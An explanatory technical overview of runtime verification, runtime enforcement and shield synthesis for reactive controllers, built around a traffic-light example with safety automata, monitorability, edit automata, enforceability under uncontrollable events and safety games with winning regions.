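# Runtime enforcement for reactive controllers: how shields differ from runtime verification and monitoring

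## What do a monitor and a wrapper each do to a reactive controller?

Runtime enforcement techniques keep a running system within a stated policy. An enforcer, or wrapper, sits between the system and its surroundings and changes what passes between them whenever the system would otherwise violate the policy. Runtime verification, a related field, uses a monitor, which reads the same traffic and reports whether the system has kept to the policy, but changes nothing. Both fields exist because trying to prove before deployment that a design can never go wrong often fails for designs of realistic size.

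The difference between a monitor and a wrapper matters more when the system is a reactive controller, meaning one that reads inputs from its environment and must produce outputs at every step, without end. Engine controllers, on-chip bus arbiters and traffic lights are examples. Nobody can pause such a system while a checker finishes its work, and switching it off is itself an output, often a dangerous one. A shield is an enforcer for these controllers. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and its running example is a traffic light, which is simple enough to illustrate all the basic definitions.

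### A traffic light and its three rules

The light stands where a highway crosses a farm road. Its controller has one input, p, which is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches and 0 otherwise. It has two outputs, the lamp for the highway and the lamp for the farm road, each red or green. Two letters describe an output, with the highway first: gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road, rg means the reverse, and rr means red for both. The controller behind this simple interface may be complicated. It may coordinate with neighbouring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust to the hour and the weather, and its engineers may never manage to verify all of it. They still want certainty about three rules:

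1. The output gg never occurs.
2. When p = 1, the output is rr.
3. The output never changes from gr to rg, or from rg to gr, without passing through rr.

Bloem and colleagues model the controller as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and input. In state q, with input x, it emits the output λ(q, x) and moves to the state δ(q, x). Both functions are complete, which means that they give a value for every pair of state and input. The machine therefore produces an output at every step, and so does a shield placed between it and the lamps. The environment is whatever supplies the inputs. Inputs and outputs together form the trace (x₀, y₀)(x₁, y₁)(x₂, y₂)…, which is infinite in principle, although an observer only ever has a finite beginning of it, called a prefix.

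A property is a set of allowed infinite traces. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Every violation shows in some finite prefix, so once gg has appeared, no later step can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a car waiting on the farm road getting green. No finite prefix violates it, because however long the car has waited, green may come at the next step. In *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier state the contrast in terms of counterexamples, which are finite sequences for safety and always infinite ones for liveness.

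All three rules of the traffic light are safety properties. None of them requires the light to let any cars cross, so a controller that shows rr forever satisfies all three.

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that checks such rules step by step. It reads the trace and enters an error state when the trace violates the property. The traffic light needs three states besides the error state: H (the highway has green), F (the farm road has green) and B (both have red). The table gives the next state for each thing the automaton can read.

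| State | rr | gr, p = 0 | rg, p = 0 | gg, or any green while p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | B | H | error | error |
| B | B | H | F | error |
| F | B | error | F | error |

Only rule 3 requires several states, because whether gr is acceptable under it depends on earlier steps. Rules 1 and 2 concern a single step, so a truth table is enough to check them.

### What a monitor can report

Model checking, the standard method before deployment, checks whether every execution of a model satisfies a property, while a monitor checks only the execution that is taking place. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes model checking as testing whether one set of traces lies inside another, and monitoring as testing whether a single trace belongs to a set, which takes far less computation for most logics. A monitor also does not need the source code or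 a model of the controller. However, the property concerns an infinite trace, and the monitor has only a prefix of it.

Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. For a property φ and a finite prefix u, the verdict is

- true, if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w;
- false, if uw violates φ for every infinite continuation w;
- inconclusive, written "?", if neither holds, so that some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

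A prefix is good if its verdict is true and bad if its verdict is false. One example is a software start-up rule that no thread may start before initialisation has finished. The verdict is "?" while neither event has occurred. If a thread starts first, the verdict becomes false, and if initialisation finishes first, it becomes true. Either verdict is final because no extension of the prefix can change it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, makes this irrevocability one of its two postulates for any monitor. The other is that a verdict must rest on a finite prefix.

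The safety automaton for the traffic light can serve as the monitor once H, B and F are labelled "?" and the error state is labelled false. No state is labelled true, because gg could come next however well the light has behaved so far. A flawless light therefore produces "?" forever. Every trace that breaks a safety property has a bad prefix, so an endless run of "?" would mean that the light had kept the rules, but nobody can observe an endless run in full.

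Other properties need a more complex construction. Bauer and colleagues start from linear-time temporal logic (LTL), a notation for properties of infinite traces with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They translate the formula and its negation into two automata over infinite traces, and mark the states in each from which some accepted trace still exists. They then make both automata deterministic and run them side by side. The verdict is false when the formula's automaton has no marked state left, and true when the negation's automaton has none left. The monitor gives its verdict as soon as the trace so far determines one. Its size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but on a collection of formulas from practice, the number of states stayed in the same range as the formula's length.

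The verdict on a compound formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. For example, before the first green, both halves of "the farm road eventually gets green, or it never does" are inconclusive, yet the whole is true of every trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) still defines the three-valued logic part by part, using families of "definitive sets" instead of single verdicts. It also argues for keeping the infinite-trace reading of LTL in runtime verification.

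### Properties that never get a verdict

For some properties, such as "the farm road gets green infinitely often", the monitor always outputs "?". Any finite prefix can continue with a green every hundred steps, which satisfies the property, or with red for ever, which violates it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad, and call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. For "infinitely often", even the empty prefix is ugly, so the monitor reduces to a single state that outputs "?".

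Such properties are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a well-known collection of specification patterns, and 43 of the monitors (44 elsewhere in the paper) consisted of only that single useless state. The requirement that every waiting car eventually gets a green light has the same problem. The usual fix is to add a deadline, such as "green within sixty steps", which makes the requirement a safety property. Bloem and colleagues added such bounds when the patterns in their tests contained liveness.

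An inconclusive verdict does not by itself make monitoring pointless, and *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) explicitly distinguishes the two. Halfway through a correct run of the traffic light, the verdict on the three rules is "?", but one gg would turn it to false. After an ugly prefix, no continuation can lead to a verdict of true or false, so one may as well switch the monitor off.

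Aceto and colleagues report that the field has no generally accepted notion of monitorability. One of their examples, adapted to the traffic light, is the property "gg never occurs, and the farm road gets green at least once". Any prefix can still turn bad through a later gg, so the property is monitorable by the definition above. Yet a light that keeps the farm road red forever violates the property without ever producing a bad prefix, so no monitor will catch it. Stricter definitions, which require a monitor to detect every violation or every satisfaction, therefore exclude the property. Aceto and colleagues treat monitorability as a spectrum on which weaker requirements for the monitor admit more properties. For safety properties, a monitor can detect every violation, which is what matters when the aim is to keep a controller from misbehaving.

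The definitions so far allow for every conceivable continuation, but a model of the system can rule some out. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system that emits p for a while, then emits either r or an error e exactly once, and after that emits only p. A monitor for "no error ever occurs" could never return true without the model, but with it the monitor returns true as soon as r appears, since no error can follow. Predictive monitors go further and estimate which continuations are likely.

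### One faulty step, handled in three ways

In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) distinguishes three roles for a component that checks a system's behaviour. In runtime verification, the component only flags what it finds. In runtime adaptation, it acts on the system after recognising a sequence of events, such as a violation. In runtime enforcement, it wraps around the system and transforms bad behaviour before it leaves the system.

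A bug that Bloem and colleagues planted in a textbook traffic light controller illustrates monitoring, enforcement and adaptation. If the last car leaves the farm road at one rare moment, the green light switches directly from the farm road to the highway. In their test run, this happens at step 7, with no emergency vehicle nearby. The controller's and enforcer's outputs in the table below come from that run, and the verdicts follow from the definitions. The adaptation column shows one of many possible repairs.

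| Step | Controller's output | Lamps with a monitor (verdict) | Lamps with adaptation | Lamps with an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | rg | rg (?) | rg | rg |
| 7 | gr | gr (false) | gr | rr |
| 8 | gr | gr (false) | rr | gr |
| 9 | gr | gr (false) | gr | gr |

The monitor's automaton is in state F, reads gr and enters the error state. The monitor immediately gives the verdict false, which is as early as the definition allows. But the lamps already show gr, and a driver who entered from the farm road a moment ago may now meet highway traffic. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) makes the general complaint that an alert may arrive after the bad event, too late to prevent it. The alert is still useful to the engineers, who now know that the controller has a bug and at which step it appeared.

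In the adaptation column, the violation at step 7 triggers a repair at step 8, which inserts one step of rr so that the crossing can clear before the controller carries on. The repair could instead restart the controller. Cassar stresses that adaptation need not correct the error and may only soften its consequences or guard against a repeat. The verdict is irrevocable, so rule 3 stays broken in this trace whatever the controller does later. In practice, monitors often include some adaptation because most runtime verification tools let the user supply code to run when a violation occurs, as Bauer and colleagues observe.

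The enforcer receives gr before the lamps do and sends them rr within the same step. At step 8 the controller still outputs gr, which is allowed after rr, so the enforcer passes it through unchanged. The lamps therefore show the legal sequence rg, rr, gr, and the only change is one extra step of red for the highway. Keeping rg would also have been legal at step 7, and a shield has to choose between such corrections without information about later steps.

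Falcone (2010), in *You Should Better Enforce than Verify*, presents enforcement as an extension of runtime verification that circumvents misbehaviour rather than only detecting it. As general advice, the title omits two drawbacks of enforcement. First, an enforcer must control the channel between the controller and the lamps, whereas a monitor only needs to observe it. Second, the enforcer in the table corrects the output but leaves the bug in the controller, and nobody will find out about the bug unless someone also keeps a log.

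Fisman and Sudit propose a role that fits none of Cassar's three. Their runtime consultant recommends actions before the controller acts and adjusts if the controller does something else, as a car's navigation system recalculates after a missed turn. Before step 7, with no emergency vehicle near, a consultant that recommended every safe output would list rr and rg, but the faulty controller could still choose gr.

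The terms for these roles vary between papers. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies "program monitors" that terminate an application, suppress its actions or insert new ones. Falcone and colleagues use "enforcement monitor" for a filter that may alter both a system's inputs and its outputs. Cassar uses "runtime monitoring" as the umbrella term for verification, adaptation and enforcement. From here on, a monitor is a component that reads a trace and reports on it without changing it. Any component that intercepts inputs or outputs and alters them so that the resulting trace satisfies the policy is an enforcer or wrapper, regardless of its original name. A shield is an enforcer for a reactive controller that acts within the same step and takes possible future moves of the environment into account.

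### Soundness and transparency

The easiest enforcer for the traffic light ignores the controller and shows rr for ever. It guarantees all three rules, and it is worthless. Enforcement therefore has two standard requirements. Let E(σ) be the trace that comes out of the enforcer when the trace σ goes in, and let "⊨" stand for "satisfies". For a finite trace and a safety property φ, satisfying φ means that the automaton has not entered its error state. Then, in the simplest form,

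- soundness: E(σ) ⊨ φ for every finite trace σ;
- transparency: if σ ⊨ φ, then E(σ) = σ.

An enforcer is sound if everything it lets through satisfies the policy, and transparent if it leaves behaviour unchanged when no change is needed. The enforcer stuck on rr is sound but not transparent, and a plain wire from controller to lamps is the reverse. "Sound" has another meaning in the literature on monitors. Aceto and colleagues call a monitor sound if its verdicts never contradict the property, which implies nothing about how the system behaves.

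These two conditions are not enough for reactive controllers, because an enforcer could meet the first by holding events back until they turned out to be harmless. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) adds other conditions, including monotonicity and instantaneity. Monotonicity means that the enforcer cannot undo output it has released, and instantaneity means that each event leaves the enforcer in the same step it arrives. A traffic light needs both, since nobody can take back a green light once drivers have acted on it.

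Transparency matters because the policy covers little of what people want from a controller. The three rules include nothing about smooth traffic, short waits or working pedestrian buttons, so these are preserved only to the extent that the enforcer leaves the controller alone. The simple formula has two weaknesses. It doesn't limit what the enforcer may do after a trace has violated the policy, so an enforcer that switched to rr permanently after step 7 would still satisfy it. It can also be too strict, because in some systems the environment can force a violation from a state that is not yet an error, and a sound enforcer must then step in while the trace is still legal. The traffic light doesn't have this second problem because rr is a legal output in every state and for every input.

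Bloem and colleagues instead require "minimum interference", which means that the shield deviates from the controller only if necessary, and as little as possible. They define this precisely by measuring the distance between the controller's outputs and the shield's outputs and the severity of the controller's violation. The distance may never exceed the severity. If the controller commits no violation, the severity is zero, so the distance must also be zero and the shield changes nothing.

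Definitions of transparency vary. In one of the most studied versions, described by Falcone and colleagues, the enforcer leaves correct sequences unchanged and reduces an incorrect sequence to its longest correct prefix, possibly up to some notion of equivalence. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) defines transparency as the minimal necessary intervention, without redundant edits or insertions. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* replaces transparency with "compliance", because no enforcer can delay some events, such as the approach of an ambulance. If the enforcer holds back other events in the meantime, the order changes and strict transparency fails. Compliance requires only that controllable events keep their order among themselves and that uncontrollable events are output as soon as they arrive. Two enforcers described as sound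 and transparent may therefore give the same guarantee about the policy but interfere with the controller in quite different ways.

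## Which policies can be enforced at run time, and by what kind of intervention?

The enforcer in the traffic light example replaced one output with another. Enforcement theory began in computer security, where it is usually acceptable to stop the supervised program, and the first enforcers could only do that. Later work allowed enforcers to suppress, insert and delay actions, which enlarged the set of policies they can guarantee. None of these interventions works unchanged on a reactive controller.

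### Halting the program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protection work this way. These mechanisms use only the steps taken so far in the current run, without information about future steps or what the program would have done in another run.

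In Schneider's framework, a policy is a test on the whole set of traces that a program can produce. Three restrictions follow from how the mechanism works:

1. The mechanism sees one trace at a time, so the policy must reduce to a test P that each trace passes or fails on its own.
2. If a finite trace τ fails P, every extension of τ must fail too. The mechanism cannot let a failing trace run on in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop first.
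3. If an infinite trace fails P, some finite prefix must already fail, because the mechanism has to step in after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so an enforcer that can only halt the program enforces nothing beyond safety.

Information-flow policies fail the first condition. For example, a policy might forbid programs from revealing a secret number. A program that always prints 7 reveals nothing about the secret, but one that prints 7 only when the secret is 7 reveals it by printing 7. When the secret is 7, both programs produce the same trace, so no test on that trace can distinguish them. In practice, enforcers block such leaks with a stricter safety policy, such as "send no messages after reading a file", which also forbids many harmless messages.

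Schneider specifies enforceable policies with security automata, which resemble the safety automaton for the traffic light but have missing transitions instead of an error state. The automaton for the file policy has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton from the first state to the second, which has no transition for sending a message. The enforcer runs the automaton alongside the program and terminates the program when its next step has no transition.

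Termination makes enforcement easier, because a program that has stopped commits no further violations. One of Schneider's examples is a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A security automaton can enforce this rule, but a seller who takes the money and then stops has not broken it. Schneider also considers a mechanism that refuses the offending step and lets the program try another. Enforcers limited to this response could enforce fewer policies, because some safety properties allow no next step after certain execution prefixes. Enforcers for reactive controllers face this limit because they cannot terminate the program.

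### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares two kinds of enforcer. A truncation automaton can only accept an action or halt the program. If legal traces must be output unchanged, truncation automata enforce exactly those safety properties that a computer can check and that the empty trace satisfies. An edit automaton can suppress an action or insert one of its own. It can also accept an action, by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, or halt the program, by suppressing every action from then on.

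An edit automaton gets its extra power from being able to suppress a series of actions that might be illegal while the program continues as if they had taken place. If the series turns out to be legal, the automaton inserts all of it at once. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

With this technique, edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. A property P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

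σ satisfies P ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ satisfy P.

In one of their examples, a user of a computer system may collect any number of credentials, log in, and repeat this forever, but may never log in as the administrator. A trace with two credential requests and no login breaks the policy, but a later login would repair it, so the policy is not a safety property. Nothing can repair an administrator login, so it is not a liveness property either. It is a renewal property, because an infinite trace is legal exactly when permitted logins keep completing the pattern. The edit automaton holds the credential requests and releases them together with the login. If no login comes, it never releases them, and its output remains the longest legal prefix of what the user attempted.

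Every safety property is a renewal property, but only some liveness properties are. For example, the requirement that a program eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property. The program could open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on. It eventually closes each resource, so the infinite trace is legal. But at least one resource is open at every moment after the first step, so an edit automaton that waited for a legal prefix would wait forever.

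### Holding events back until the trace is good

Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, build enforcers around a buffer. They classify every finite trace by whether it would satisfy the property if the run ended there, and by whether later events could change that. The resulting four classes determine both the verdict a monitor reports and the operation an enforcer performs.

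| Trace so far | Monitor's verdict | Enforcer's operation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the property, and so does every continuation | true | off: let everything through from now on |
| Satisfies the property, but some continuation does not | currently true | dump: release the buffer and the new event |
| Violates the property, but some continuation satisfies it | currently false | store: add the new event to the buffer |
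| Violates the property, and so does every continuation | false | halt |

When a trace is incorrect, the enforcer should output its longest correct prefix, so every incorrect infinite trace must have one. Falcone and colleagues prove that the properties meeting this condition are exactly the "response properties", where an infinite trace is correct if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes are. This is the renewal idea in a form suited to finite automata. Edit automata need infinitely many states for many such properties, but their construction needs only finitely many, plus a separate, unbounded buffer.

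Shankar, Rollet and colleagues, in *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*, give a worked example with eleven input events. Their enforcer releases the first event immediately. The second makes the trace incorrect but repairable, so the enforcer starts storing events. It discards the seventh because no continuation could have satisfied the property after it. The eleventh makes the trace correct, and the enforcer releases it with the eight stored events, after nine steps without output. A real buffer can fill up, and dropping the oldest or newest event could break the property. Their enforcer therefore removes as few events as possible, and only events whose removal leaves the property's automaton in the same state. From then on, it reports that it is running in a degraded mode.

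### What a monitor can judge and an enforcer can guarantee

The sets of enforceable and monitorable properties overlap, but neither contains the other. Safety properties belong to both, as do properties such as "p always holds or q eventually does". "Every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" is enforceable by buffering but not monitorable, since a three-valued monitor would output "?" forever. The enforcer only has to hold each request, and whatever follows it, until the acknowledgement arrives, which doesn't require a verdict on the infinite trace.

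Conversely, a property can be monitorable but not enforceable. An example adapted to the traffic light is "gg never occurs, and from some point on the highway stays green for good". It is monitorable because a gg at any time would prove a violation. If the controller alternates between gr and rr forever, the trace is incorrect. Yet every prefix that ends in gr is correct as it stands, so there is no longest correct prefix for an enforcer to output. Enforcing the property would require knowing that a particular green was the start of the permanent one.

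The comparison depends on what a monitor must do. Falcone and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, under which a monitor only has to give different verdicts to finite traces that currently satisfy the property and those that currently violate it. With the four verdicts in the table, a monitor can do this for every property that a finite automaton of their kind can express. In the request example, the verdict is "currently false" while a request is open and "currently true" otherwise. Under this definition, monitors do cover more properties than buffering enforcers, but their verdicts on many properties never become final.

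### Actions that an enforcer can see but not prevent

All these results assume that the enforcer can block any action it observes. Schneider already noticed that this assumption fails for the passage of time. "Nobody waits for the resource longer than m seconds" is a safety property, but a halting enforcer cannot guarantee it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is m execution steps instead, the enforcer can halt the program before it exceeds the limit.

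*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general condition. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent by terminating the system, and only observable ones, such as clock ticks. Informally, a policy is enforceable if every violation becomes irreparable at an action that the enforcer could have prevented. A computer must also be able to decide which finite traces can still be part of a legal run, and the empty trace must be legal.

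Basin and colleagues illustrate the condition with two policies about time. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. It passes the test, because only a login can violate it, and the enforcer can block logins until enough ticks have gone by. The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and it fails:

- A request arrives. The enforcer must let it through, because the delivery may come in time.
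- Three ticks follow. The trace is still legal, because a delivery could come before the next tick.
- The fourth tick arrives without a delivery. The policy is now broken, and the enforcer could not have prevented the tick.

Terminating the system earlier would not make the policy enforceable, because it would also cut off runs in which the delivery was about to arrive on time. A monitor avoids this problem and reports the violation at the fourth tick.

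If a policy is given as a deterministic finite automaton, an engineer can find this defect by looking for a state from which a merely observable action leads to a violation. Basin and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for finite automata in general, so the known methods can take exponential time. For automata with a stack, no algorithm can solve it.

Their enforcer can prevent a delivery but cannot make one. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) classifies actions more finely, as observable, suppressable, causable or any combination of these. If deliveries are causable, an enforcer can meet the deadline by making one itself after the third tick, although it will sometimes preempt a delivery that was already on its way. In the traffic light example, an enforcer that edits only outputs can observe that an ambulance is approaching or a step has passed, but it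 cannot suppress or cause either event. Enforcers that also edit inputs have a separate enforceability condition. The lamp settings are both suppressable and causable, and enforcement for reactive controllers depends on that combination.

### Four interventions at the traffic light

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* rules out halting and delaying from the start, and Bloem and colleagues say that having to act without delay is what makes shields distinctively difficult. The faulty traffic light from the previous section shows why. At step 7, its controller switches directly from rg to gr, which breaks rule 3.

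In the theory, halting ends the trace and leaves a legal prefix. At the crossing, the trace continues after the controller halts, because the lamps still show something and vehicles still arrive. If the controller stops at step 7 and the lamps stay at rg, the farm road will still be green when the next ambulance arrives, which breaks rule 2. Switching the lamps to rr would be safe, but the enforcer would then be choosing an output, not just halting the controller.

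**Suppressing.** The enforcer can remove the faulty gr, but the lamps still need a setting for step 7. If the hardware keeps the previous setting, it has in effect inserted rg. That is legal at step 7, but it would break rule 2 if an ambulance were nearby.

**Inserting.** An edit automaton could insert rr before the faulty gr. The lamps would show rr at step 7, the controller's gr at step 8, and its output for step 8 at step 9. From then on, the lamps are one step behind the controller, and every further insertion adds another step of delay. If an ambulance arrives at step 20 and the controller correctly answers rr, the lamps show its output from step 19, which may be green and therefore violate the policy.

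**Delaying.** Delaying outputs does not help enforce the three rules, because the automaton can check each output as soon as it appears. Waiting could help only with properties such as "every waiting car eventually gets green", and the lamps would have no setting while the enforcer waited. The inputs also depend on the lamps. A car on the farm road leaves only after its light turns green, so the events the enforcer is waiting for may never occur while it waits. Shankar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that sender and receiver run asynchronously, so that delaying one event does not affect later ones. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar limit for email. An enforcer cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it.

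The remaining option, substitution, suppresses one output and inserts another in the same step, so exactly one output leaves for each one that arrives. This avoids the growing lag and the missing outputs, but an enforcer limited to substitution cannot enforce properties beyond safety without disturbing correct controllers.

To see why, take the requirement that a waiting car eventually gets green. Suppose that the enforcer must answer within the step and must leave every satisfactory trace unchanged. A controller that shows the car red for any finite number of steps and then green satisfies the requirement. At each red step, green may still follow, so the enforcer has to let the red through, even if the controller never gives green. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reaches the same limit for AI agents that use software tools. If actions are irreversible and the enforcer must leave every compliant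 prefix alone, it can enforce only safety policies, a strictly smaller class than edit automata can enforce. Unlike an enforcer for a traffic light, which must always show some signal, that enforcer may still refuse an action outright.

Substitution cannot enforce even every safety property. The enforcer cannot stop the controller, so it needs a legal replacement at every step. Schneider pointed out this difficulty for enforcers that are not allowed to terminate a program. Substitution can enforce the three rules because rr is always legal.

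### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, the rule that a waiting car eventually gets green becomes the rule that it gets green within b steps. The safety automaton needs only a counter that starts when a car arrives, and it enters the error state if the counter reaches b before the farm road turns green. Few drivers would be satisfied with a guarantee of green at some unspecified time, and Falcone and colleagues observe in their survey of runtime techniques that most users want a bounded requirement.

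However, the bounded requirement is stricter than the original. A controller that makes successive cars wait one step, then two, then three, and so on eventually gives every car green, but it violates the deadline for every b. An enforcer for the bounded version will override this controller, and also a sensible one that holds the farm road at red for b + 1 steps to clear a queue on the highway. A larger b causes fewer such interventions, but it lets cars wait longer and adds states to the automaton, up to b copies of each original state. A deadline in seconds can be converted to a deadline in steps only if the steps arrive on time.

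A deadline can also conflict with the other rules. Suppose that b is 60, the highway has green, and a car has been waiting since step 0. Rule 3 requires rr between the two greens, so the lamps must show rr by step 59 for the car to get green at step 60. An output of gr at step 59 would break no rule yet, but it would make a violation at step 60 certain. The enforcer must therefore override that output while the trace is still legal.

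Even that precaution fails if an ambulance is near at step 60, because rule 2 then requires rr. Acting earlier doesn't help if ambulances are near for all sixty steps, because no sequence of outputs then satisfies both rule 2 and the deadline. A monitor can still report the missed deadline, but an enforcer that edits only the outputs can't prevent it. The engineers have to weaken the requirement, for instance by pausing the counter while p = 1. The enforcer can then always meet the deadline if it stays in the winning region, the set of states from which it can avoid an error whatever the environment does.

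## How does a shield know that it must act before anything has gone wrong?

In the deadline example, the enforcer had to override the controller at step 59, before the controller had broken any rule. The safety automaton alone is not enough to determine when to do this, because it registers only violations that have already happened. Before deployment, engineers therefore treat the automaton as a game between the system and its environment, and compute every state from which the environment could force an error.

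### The safety game

The positions of the game are the automaton's states. Each round has two moves:

1. The environment picks an input, such as p = 1.
2. The system sees that input and picks an output, such as rr.

The automaton's transition function δ then gives the next state, and a new round begins. The system wins if the play continues forever without reaching the error state, and loses otherwise.

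The order of the moves matters. A traffic light controller reads p before it sets the lamps, so it can respond to every ambulance with rr. If it had to set the lamps first, any green could turn out to be illegal, and only permanent red would be safe. The system sees the current input but never later ones. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every sequence of inputs that might occur, even though the environment is not really hostile.

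A strategy for the system gives an output for each combination of state and input. It can ignore how the play reached the current state, because in a safety game a player who can win can do so without that information. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy.

### Working backwards from the error

The standard method, which *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) sets out, starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those where the system could get stuck:

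W₀ = all states except the error state

Wₙ₊₁ = { q ∈ Wₙ : for every input i there is an output o such that δ(q, i, o) ∈ Wₙ }

The sets can only shrink, and the automaton has finitely many states, so eventually a round removes nothing. The remaining set is a fixpoint of the calculation and is called the winning region. From each state in it, the system can answer every input with an output that leads to another state in the region, so it can avoid errors forever. From a state removed in round n, the environment can force an error within n steps.

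*AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) computes the complement instead. It starts with the error states and keeps adding any state where some input leaves the system only outputs that lead into the set collected so far.

A shorter version of the deadline example shows how the rounds work. Suppose a car is waiting on the farm road and must get green within three steps. In state Hₙ, the highway had green in the last step and the car has waited n steps. State Bₙ is the same, except that both roads had red in the last step. The state "served" covers everything after the car gets green, and it counts as safe. The table shows which states each round removes under three versions of the rules.

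| | No ambulances | Ambulances possible | Ambulances possible, counter paused while p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 removes | H₂ | H₂, B₂ | H₂ |
| Round 2 removes | nothing | H₁, B₁ | nothing |
| Round 3 removes | – | H₀, B₀ | – |
| Winning region | H₀, H₁, B₀, B₁, B₂, served | served | H₀, H₁, B₀, B₁, B₂, served |

Without ambulances, H₂ is lost because the car needs green in the next step, but rule 3 forbids a direct change from gr to rg. H₁ is not lost, because rr leads to B₂, where rg is legal. A shield must therefore replace gr with rr in H₁, which corresponds to step 59 of the longer example.

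If ambulances can arrive at any time, one may arrive in B₂ and force another rr, so B₂ is a losing state too. The losing states then extend back to H₀, where the car's wait begins, so no controller can guarantee these rules from H₀, with or without a shield. The engineers learn this before they build anything. Pausing the counter while p = 1 restores the winning region.

In physical settings, the lost states can be some distance from the danger. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) applies the calculation to a delivery drone on a grid with buildings and a southwest wind. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind can push it into the building either way. The first round marks this cell as dangerous, and the next two rounds mark cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

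The game's states must contain everything that affects the outcome. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car near a wall. When the car's braking power is limited, the same position can be safe at low speed but make a crash unavoidable at high speed. A game whose states included only the car's position would therefore give the wrong winning region.

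### One bad output, and then the next input decides

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the need for early action with an automaton with three states, r₀, r₁ and an error state. At each step, it reads one input bit i and one output bit o. In r₀, the automaton stays where it is if o equals i and moves to r₁ if they differ. In r₁, one value of the next input leads to the error state and the other avoids it, regardless of the output.

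The first round of the calculation removes r₁, because the environment can pick the harmful input, and then no output helps. The second round removes nothing, since the system can always stay in r₀ by copying the input. The winning region is therefore {r₀}.

Suppose that the automaton is in r₀, the input is 0 and the controller outputs 1. The automaton moves to r₁, and a monitor reports "?" because the next input may be harmless. If the harmful input arrives instead, the monitor reports false in that step, but by then no output can prevent the violation. A shield intervenes one step earlier by replacing the 1 with a 0, which keeps the automaton in r₀.

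The 2017 journal version of *Shield Synthesis* defines an output as wrong if it takes the trace out of the winning region, even if the trace has not yet violated any rule. The shield may change the controller's behaviour only once the controller has produced a wrong output. This definition therefore allows early correction, which the simple version of transparency would forbid.

### Which futures count

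The monitor and the shield in this example react at different times because they use different quantifiers over future inputs (i₁, i₂, …) and outputs (o₁, o₂, …):

- A monitor reports false if every continuation leads to an error: ∀i₁ ∀o₁ ∀i₂ ∀o₂ … error.
- A shield changes an output if it would lead to a state from which the environment can force an error: ∃i₁ ∀o₁ ∃i₂ ∀o₂ … error.

In the second line, the environment may choose each input in response to the outputs so far. The first condition implies the second, so a shield never needs to wait longer than a monitor. The two conditions coincide for the three original traffic light rules, because rr is always legal and the winning region therefore contains all of H, B and F. That is why the monitor and the enforcer in the first section both reacted at step 7.

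A monitor can also use the game. Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability*, replace the three verdicts with four:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Violation | No continuation satisfies the specification |
| Unrealizable | Some continuation satisfies it, but the environment can force a violation |
| Realizable | Some continuation violates it, but the system can make sure that it holds |
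| Fulfilled | Every continuation satisfies it |

One example is a car's ignition controller, which must charge a coil before it emits a spark and may start charging only after an ignition request. Every request must eventually lead to a spark. In the sample run, the controller fails to charge the coil after the second request. A three-valued monitor stays inconclusive because the driver may try again. The four-valued monitor switches to "unrealizable" because no spark can follow without another request. When the driver does try again and the coil charges, the verdict returns to "realizable". The warning was still justified, because a correct controller would not have depended on another request.

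Such a monitor detects bugs earlier, but it still cannot change the output. In the three-state example, it would report "unrealizable" at r₁, where only a favorable input can prevent the violation. A shield needs both the winning region and control of the output.

Reacting early is not always desirable. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe that most runtime verification and much of the older work on enforcement consider only the trace. They think this makes sense for most applications, because a real environment shows only some of its theoretically possible behaviours. A system may work correctly for years even if a hostile environment could make it fail. But they warn that when the system learns as it runs, waiting until the trace is about to violate the specification may be too late.

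### Choosing a correction

The winning region W determines both when the shield must intervene and which corrections it can make, since any output that keeps the play in W is safe. If several outputs qualify, the choice affects how long the shield must keep overriding the controller.

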